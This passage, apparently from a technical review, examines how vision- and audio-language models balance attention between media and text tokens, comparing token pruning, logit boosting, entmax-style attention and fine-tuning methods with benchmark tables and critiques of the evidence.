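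The later rows are weaker evidence than they look, because removing the image at token 200 can't affect an answer that ends before then. On HallusionBench, the average reduction in prompt tokens at that point was only 1.3% for the 8B model, because the study counts zero for answers that had already finished or that grew longer than the original. Hardly any answers there tested late removal. On LogicVista, the 32B model had an average reduction of 37.5% at the same point, and its accuracy was still 5.6 points below the baseline.

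The same study also removed the image tokens from the last layers for the whole answer. Qwen3-VL-8B has 36 layers, and its WeMath accuracy was 73.1% when the tokens were removed from about the last 5 layers, 70.5% for the last 10 and 52.1% for the last 15. Its LogicVista accuracy was 47.5%, 40.0% and 26.1% respectively, compared with 50.9% when the tokens stayed in every layer.

How many layers need to process the image tokens depends on the kind of answer. In *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026) tested removing the image tokens at every depth in models from the LLaVA, Qwen and InternVL families. When the tokens were removed early, single-letter multiple-choice answers held up fairly well, but captions got much worse. Captions approached their original quality only when the image tokens remained until late layers. Fine-tuning recovered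 part of the loss.

Ghosh and colleagues also replaced the image tokens in a late layer with their versions from an earlier one, and the captions barely changed. Doing the same to text tokens did much more damage. So the later layers add little to the image tokens, but the model still uses these tokens. A design could therefore stop updating them but keep them available, which would save much of the feed-forward computation.

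### Faster isn't the same as more accurate

Pruning is much better supported as a way to save time than as a way to improve answers, though it often saves less time than the number of removed tokens would suggest. FastV needs attention weights that fast implementations such as FlashAttention never store. Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, point out that this can cancel the benefit, and that comparing every pair of tokens for similarity also takes a lot of computation. Huo and Li note that with FlashAttention, pruning inside the language model can raise peak memory use. FrameFusion compares only matching positions in neighbouring frames, and its compression steps took 0.6–4% of the running time. With 30% of the tokens left, it made the models 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast overall.

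Takezoe and colleagues' own method kept 5.6% of the image tokens, which made reading the prompt 2.3 times as fast but the whole response only 1.5 times as fast. Wu and colleagues report a 3.5-fold speedup for LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 0.42 to 0.12 seconds. The 0.42 is doubtful because the 13B model took 0.27 seconds with all its tokens, and a model nearly twice the size shouldn't be faster. The 13B model's speedup was 1.5-fold.

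Chen and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-13B with half its image tokens removed ran as fast as the full 7B model (0.34 seconds per question) and was more accurate on A-OKVQA (80.5% against 76.7%). They removed tokens at random before the language model, so the test shows the benefit of a shorter input but not what FastV's ranking adds.

Gains in accuracy are less consistent. Wu and colleagues' three-point gain on MVBench is the best example, but other methods and models lost accuracy on the same benchmark. FrameFusion lowered LLaVA-Video-7B's score from 61.9% to 59.7% with 70% of the tokens removed. On Qwen3-VL-8B, Huo and Li's method lowered the score by 5.4 points, and another method, VidCom², lowered it by 1.4 with three quarters of the tokens removed. On one of the hidden-item tests, FrameFusion raised the scores of three of six models by up to 10.7 points and lowered those of the other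 three by up to 2.7.

Hiding tokens without deleting them can separate the effect on accuracy from the effect on speed. In *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow*, Liu, Choi and colleagues (2026) blocked attention from the text to selected image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B but left attention between image tokens unchanged. This saves no time, and the visible tokens can still carry information from the hidden ones. Hiding the 90% of image tokens with the weakest links to the text barely changed the results, while hiding the 10% with the strongest links more than halved accuracy on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photos.

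To estimate the possible gain, Liu and colleagues tried hiding a range of fractions of the tokens, such as 10% to 90% in steps of 10, and counted a question as correct if any fraction produced the right answer. Accuracy rose from 55.6% to 61.6% on RealWorldQA, from 47.8% to 49.9% on TextVQA and from 47.0% to 50.3% on a counting test. Part of this gain may be luck, because a model that gets several tries at each question will score higher even if the changes are arbitrary. Hiding random tokens with the same number of tries would show how much of the gain is due to luck.

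## Can the balance be changed without removing tokens?

Developers can shift attention while keeping every token, either by changing the attention scores as the model runs or by training the model further. Directing attention to the evidence for a particular word or question has improved answers the most. Raising attention to a whole image or recording has helped less, and has sometimes made answers much worse.

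### Adding a constant to the scores

The contradiction tests described earlier used the simplest method, which adds a constant $c$ to the logit of every token of one kind. Because $e^{s+c} = e^c e^s$, this multiplies the group's odds by $e^c$, whatever the number of tokens. If the group had a share $A$ of a head's attention, its new share $A'$ satisfies

$$\frac{A'}{1-A'} = e^{c} \times \frac{A}{1-A}$$

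The table gives the new share for three starting points.

| Share before | $c = 1$ | $c = 2$ | $c = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 28% | 51% |
| 20% | 40% | 65% | 83% |
| 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

Within one head, adding $c = 1$ to the attention logits of the image tokens raises the image's total share of attention as much as replacing each token with 2.7 copies would. Unlike copying, it also raises the attention each image token gets.

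Adding the same constant to every image token's score doesn't change the balance within the image. In the earlier example with nineteen wall tokens and one cup token, $c = 1$ raises the cup's weight from 3.3% to only 4.2%, while the wall's rises from 63% to 80% and the text's falls from 34% to 16%. This may be why the boost used by Wu, Kale and Raghunathan, which helped models notice contradictions, added only 1 to 2 points on ordinary visual questions.

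Other methods are more selective. *BOS Summary* (2026) describes VAF, which boosts image tokens only in the middle layers, and VAR, which moves attention from image sinks to patches with content.

### Boosting audio in the middle layers

*Pay More Attention to Audio* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes MATA, a method for audio models that multiplies attention logits instead of adding to them. MATA multiplies the logits of all audio tokens by 1.1 in layers 10 to 20, but only for the last position in the sequence, which produces the next token. The table shows accuracy on two benchmarks of 1,000 recordings each. Ke-Omni-R is a version of Qwen2.5-Omni with further training in reasoning.

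| Benchmark | Model | Without MATA | With MATA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | Qwen2-Audio-7B | 59.4% | 64.8% |
| MMAU | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 71.1% | 73.6% |
| MMAR | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 56.6% | 61.2% |
| MMAR | Ke-Omni-R-7B | 64.1% | 66.8% |

The layers and the factor of 1.1 gave the best result among the settings Wang and colleagues compared on MMAU, so the MMAU gains may slightly overstate the benefit. The gains on MMAR with the same settings are better evidence, but they were uneven. Accuracy on music questions rose by 9.7 points for Qwen2.5-Omni and fell by one point for Ke-Omni-R.

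It isn't clear that more attention to audio caused these gains, because multiplying a logit by 1.1 raises it only if it is positive. Suppose an audio token has a logit of 2 and a text token has 3. MATA raises the audio logit to 2.2, so the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.8. Logits of −3 and −2 give the same softmax weights as 2 and 3, but MATA lowers the audio logit to −3.3, so the gap grows to 1.3. MATA also widens the differences between audio tokens' logits, which could help by itself. Wang and colleagues report attention only for the unmodified model, so their results don't show how MATA affected audio's share of attention.

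The method's effect also depends on which layers it is applied to. In layers 0 to 10, the same boost cut Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on MMAU from 71.1% to 0.9%. That is far below chance, so the model had presumably stopped giving usable answers. Large logits could explain the collapse, since the boost would add 5 to a logit of 50, multiplying the token's odds by about 150.

### Boosting at the right word

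A model may need the image for one word of its answer and the text for another. Gupta and colleagues tested this with pictures whose captions gave the wrong spatial relation, such as saying that a zebra faced away from a person when it faced towards them. The model had to state the relation in the picture and then the one in the caption. They boosted either the image throughout the answer, or the image at the first word of the picture's relation and the text at the first word of the caption's relation.

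| Model | Both right, no boost | Image always boosted | Timed boosts | Caption right, no boost | Image always boosted | Timed boosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 21.3% | 8.6% | 49.8% | 54.1% | 12.9% | 84.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 28.5% | 16.5% | 37.1% | 63.9% | 30.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.7% | 16.1% | 53.4% | 81.4% | 30.7% | 87.6% |

Timed boosts helped all three models, most of all LLaVA-OneVision, which had been attending mainly to the text even when it described the picture. Boosting the image constantly lowered scores on the caption by 34 to 51 points. It also made two of the three models worse at describing the picture, so more attention to an image can hurt performance even when the question is about the image.

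These boosts were very strong. Gupta and colleagues multiply the attention weights of the chosen tokens by $\beta$ and rescale all the weights to sum to 1, which is the same as adding $\ln \beta$ to the logits. A token's weight then grows by a factor of

$$\gamma = \frac{\beta}{1 - A + \beta A}$$

The value of $\gamma$ was about 11 for LLaVA-OneVision and 13 for Qwen2.5-VL. In a head where the image has 5% of the attention, a $\gamma$ of 11 raises the image's share to 55%, which requires $\beta \approx 23$, or $c \approx 3.1$. A milder constant boost might do much less damage. The timed version also relied on a prescribed answer format, which ordinary conversation lacks, to make it easy to know which words needed the image.

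*See Only When Needed* (June 2026) describes a method that automatically boosts attention to the image only for words with a high risk of error, mainly in deeper layers. *Focus Matters* (2026) instead takes the tokens that get little attention and replaces their value vectors with an average. This made captions less likely to mention invented objects, with a much smaller effect on mentions of real ones. Changing what tokens contribute can therefore correct some errors without directly changing their attention weights.

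Blocking experiments support the idea that timing matters. When Gupta and colleagues blocked LLaVA-OneVision-7B's access to the image while it was naming a fruit, accuracy fell from 65% to 15%. Blocking access during the introductory words ("The fruit in the image is") did not reduce accuracy.

They also blocked the first token in the prompt, a strong attention sink, throughout the answer. LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on fruit rose from 64.9% to 71.1%, mostly because the model gave a valid answer in 100% of cases instead of 93.8%. Among valid answers, accuracy rose only from about 69% to 71%, and in Qwen2.5-VL-3B it fell from about 69% to 67%. These results give little evidence that the sink had been taking attention from the image.

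### Replacing or sharpening softmax

Temperature is a number $\theta$ that divides every logit before softmax. A value below 1 widens the gaps between logits and concentrates attention on the tokens with the highest logits. Veličković and colleagues propose adaptive temperature, which sets $\theta$ for each query from the entropy of its attention weights, a measure of how evenly they are spread. The method can sharpen the weights more when they are more spread out.

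Alpha-entmax goes further and can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero. For logits $z_i$ and a setting $\alpha > 1$, the weights are

$$a_i = \big[(\alpha - 1)\,z_i - \tau\big]_+^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

The brackets turn negative numbers into zero, and the threshold $\tau$ is the value that makes the weights sum to 1. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the function becomes softmax.

The cup example shows how this changes the balance. It again has 20 video tokens, with text logits of 1 and 2 and wall logits of 0. In the last three rows, one of the video tokens shows the cup and has a logit of 3.

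| Video | Attention function | Cup | Wall | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 wall tokens | Softmax | – | 66% | 34% |
| | Softmax, $\theta = 0.5$ | – | 24% | 76% |
| | Alpha-entmax, $\alpha = 1.5$ | – | 0% | 100% |
| 19 wall tokens, 1 cup token | Softmax | 41% | 39% | 21% |
| | Softmax, $\theta = 0.5$ | 83% | 4% | 13% |
| | Alpha-entmax, $\alpha = 1.5$ | 83% | 0% | 17% |

With alpha-entmax, a thousand more wall tokens would change nothing, because they would all fall below the threshold. This would directly address dilution by repeated background. But neither method favors video as such, so if the cup token's logit were lower than those of the text tokens, sharpening would make the text more dominant.

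Neither paper tests its method on multimodal input in its main experiments. In the small network trained to find the highest value in a set, adaptive temperature raised accuracy from 53.8% to 57.7% with 1,024 items, and from 12.4% to 14.0% with 16,384. Veličković and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma 2B to carry out 30 algorithms written as text, and the version with adaptive temperature did better on nearly all of them. Adding it to Gemma without training didn't work well, because one number often spans several tokens and the method pushed attention towards a single token. The same problem could arise with an object that covers several image patches. Veličković and colleagues call the method ad hoc and note that attention still disperses eventually.

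Vasylenko and colleagues got larger gains by combining alpha-entmax with a learned rescaling of the logits. They trained text models with 420 million parameters on contexts of 2,048 tokens, then tested whether the models could find a passkey hidden in 16,000 tokens of text. The model that combined both methods found it 97.4% of the time, compared with 0.8% for softmax and 1.2% for alpha-entmax alone. On a copying task, alpha-entmax alone failed at lengths where softmax was still almost perfect. A fixed threshold can discard tokens that the model needs, which would be a serious risk for captions or transcripts.

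### Mixed examples and closer keys

Training can change the logits themselves. When Wu, Kale and Raghunathan fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on prompts that each combined a text instruction and an image instruction, the attention imbalance fell. The model's detection of contradictions between text and images doubled, although none of the training examples was about contradictions. Accuracy also rose on two visual reasoning benchmarks, by 2.4 points on HardBLINK and by 2.4 and 4.4 points on the static and moving parts of SAT, and it rose by 1.2 points on MMMU.

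I find this method a more convincing remedy for imbalance than the inference-time boosts, because it needs no new data and the gains appeared on tasks the model wasn't trained on. But the model also practised handling two instructions at once, which could help it compare two sources regardless of any change in its attention. Training on pairs of text instructions would be a useful control.

MaLoRA, from Zheng and colleagues, aims at the separation between image and text keys. It builds on LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model by adding small trainable matrices while the original weights stay fixed. MaLoRA gives the two kinds of token separate corrections:

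$$K = H W_k + \lambda\,\big[\,g\,\Delta K_{\text{image}} + (1-g)\,\Delta K_{\text{text}}\,\big]$$

$H$ contains the tokens' vectors, $W_k$ is the original key matrix, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the corrections. A small network learns the gate $g$, which should be near 1 for image tokens and near 0 for text. One extra loss pulls the two groups of keys together, and another preserves the relations among the image keys. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned separately for each benchmark.

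| Benchmark | Original model | LoRA | MaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar | 67.7% | 70.3% | 75.0% |
| DynaMath | 33.6% | 36.2% | 41.4% |
| WeMath | 58.5% | 68.1% | 70.8% |
| ChartQA | 79.0% | 79.9% | 80.2% |
| TextVQA | 72.2% | 72.9% | 73.3% |

LoRA is the fair baseline because it used the same training data. The gains over it in this table range from 0.3 to 5.2 points.

Most of the gain seems to come from something other than aligning the keys. On WeMath, the full method beat LoRA by 2.7 points on Qwen3-VL and 1.8 on LLaVA-1.5. Without the alignment loss, it still beat LoRA by 1.6 and 1.7 points. With the alignment loss alone, the gain on Qwen3-VL was less than 0.1 points. The keys also moved very little. At an early layer of Qwen3-VL, the distance between image and text keys fell only from 0.44 to 0.41. Using separate corrections for image and text tokens may be a better way to fine-tune,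 even without alignment.

### Training attention on the relevant part

Ordinary training rewards a correct answer but doesn't specify which patches the model should use. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2025), in *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens*, add a loss that does. They mark the patches that matter, such as the points where two lines cross, and smooth the marks into a target distribution $P$. If $Q^{(l)}$ is the last answer token's attention to the image in layer $l$, averaged over heads, the added loss over $L$ layers is

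$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{Q_i^{(l)}}$$

The loss is zero when the model's attention matches the target. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with the same fine-tuning plus this loss.

| Task | Model | Original | Fine-tuned | With attention loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count line crossings | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 27.9% | 49.1% | 55.7% |
| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47.6% | 62.6% | 70.2% |
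| Say whether two points are connected | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50.0% | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49.6% | 53.8% | 62.2% |
| Point to an object in a photo | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 5.8% | 9.5% | 16.5% |
| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16.8% | 26.3% | 35.8% |

On RefCOCO, an established test of how well a model finds the object a phrase describes, the gain over ordinary fine-tuning was only 0.6 to 0.8 points, from a baseline of about 90%.

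Esmaeilkhani and Latecki's result is good evidence that attention to the right patches helps, but not that the image needs more attention in total. They rescale the attention to the image to sum to 1 before computing the loss, so an image with 5% of the total attention could match the target perfectly. After ordinary fine-tuning, the patches with line crossings still got less attention than the average patch, and only the extra loss reversed this. The extra loss also uses location labels that the baseline never received. Training the baseline to write out those locations would show how much of the gain comes from the labels.

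In *Listen First, Then Answer*, Jeong, Mousavi and colleagues (2026) first trained Qwen2.5-Omni to identify when a phrase occurs in a speech recording. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers whose reasoning cited times in the audio. The reward counts the citations but doesn't check whether the times are right.

| Training | Attention to audio | MMAU, speech | MMAR, speech |
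|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 70.6% | 59.9% |
| Locating phrases | 9.4% | 71.2% | 61.2% |
| Reasoning examples without times | 9.8% | 74.5% | 62.9% |
| Full method | 10.3% | 74.5% | 64.6% |

Learning to locate phrases produced most of the rise in attention but only a small part of the gain in accuracy. In another comparison, reinforcement learning without the reward for citing times scored 74.2% on MMAU speech, about one correct answer fewer than the full method. Better reasoning probably explains more of the improvement than increased attention to audio.

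*OPD-V* (Aniri, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest gains. A copy of the model sees an enlarged crop of the relevant part of a picture and scores each word the model writes from the full picture. Training focuses on words that become less likely when a black rectangle covers part of the crop. This raised Qwen3.5-4B's average over six tests of fine visual detail from 64.3% to 80.0%. Vision-OPD, an earlier method that also uses crops, reached 77.1% with the same training data, so most of the gain was available without the new signal, which the researchers describe as modality balance.

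### Do text tasks suffer?

Boosting attention to audio or image tokens can't change the answer to a text-only prompt, which contains no such tokens. It can do harm in mixed prompts where the text holds the answer, as the loss of caption accuracy in Gupta and colleagues' test shows. The questions in MMAU and MMAR are about recordings, so these benchmarks are poor tests for this kind of damage from MATA.

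Fine-tuning can also change a model's text-only answers, but the benchmarks reported for MaLoRA and the attention loss all involve images. After training with MaLoRA on WeMath alone, Qwen2.5-VL did worse than the original model on five of ten other image benchmarks, and LLaVA-1.5 did worse on seven of ten. Ordinary LoRA usually harmed performance more. Vasylenko and colleagues trained models from scratch using alpha-entmax with rescaling, and these did about as well on short text tasks as models using softmax.

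### What would a good balance be?

Equal attention per token (an MDI of 1) is a poor target because tokens carry different amounts of information. In the four-second clip with the cups, the question determines what the model has to look for, while most patches of wall could be removed without any effect. Equal attention per token would still give the 784 video tokens 98.5% of the attention and the dozen question tokens 1.5%. Sampling the clip twice as densely would halve the question's share, even if every new frame repeated an old one.

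The right balance of attention between text and video changes from word to word, so equal totals aren't a good target. Aniri and colleagues measure attention to the image relative to the text but don't treat equality as the goal.

It is more sensible to require that exact repetition not change the balance. If a token appears $r$ times, subtracting $\ln r$ from the logit of each copy gives all the copies together the influence of one. This is the opposite of the correction for merged tokens. It would stop a static background from gaining attention just because the software sampled it more often. The drawback is that repetition can be evidence. If the user asks how long the woman held the cup, the answer depends partly on how many frames show it in her hand.
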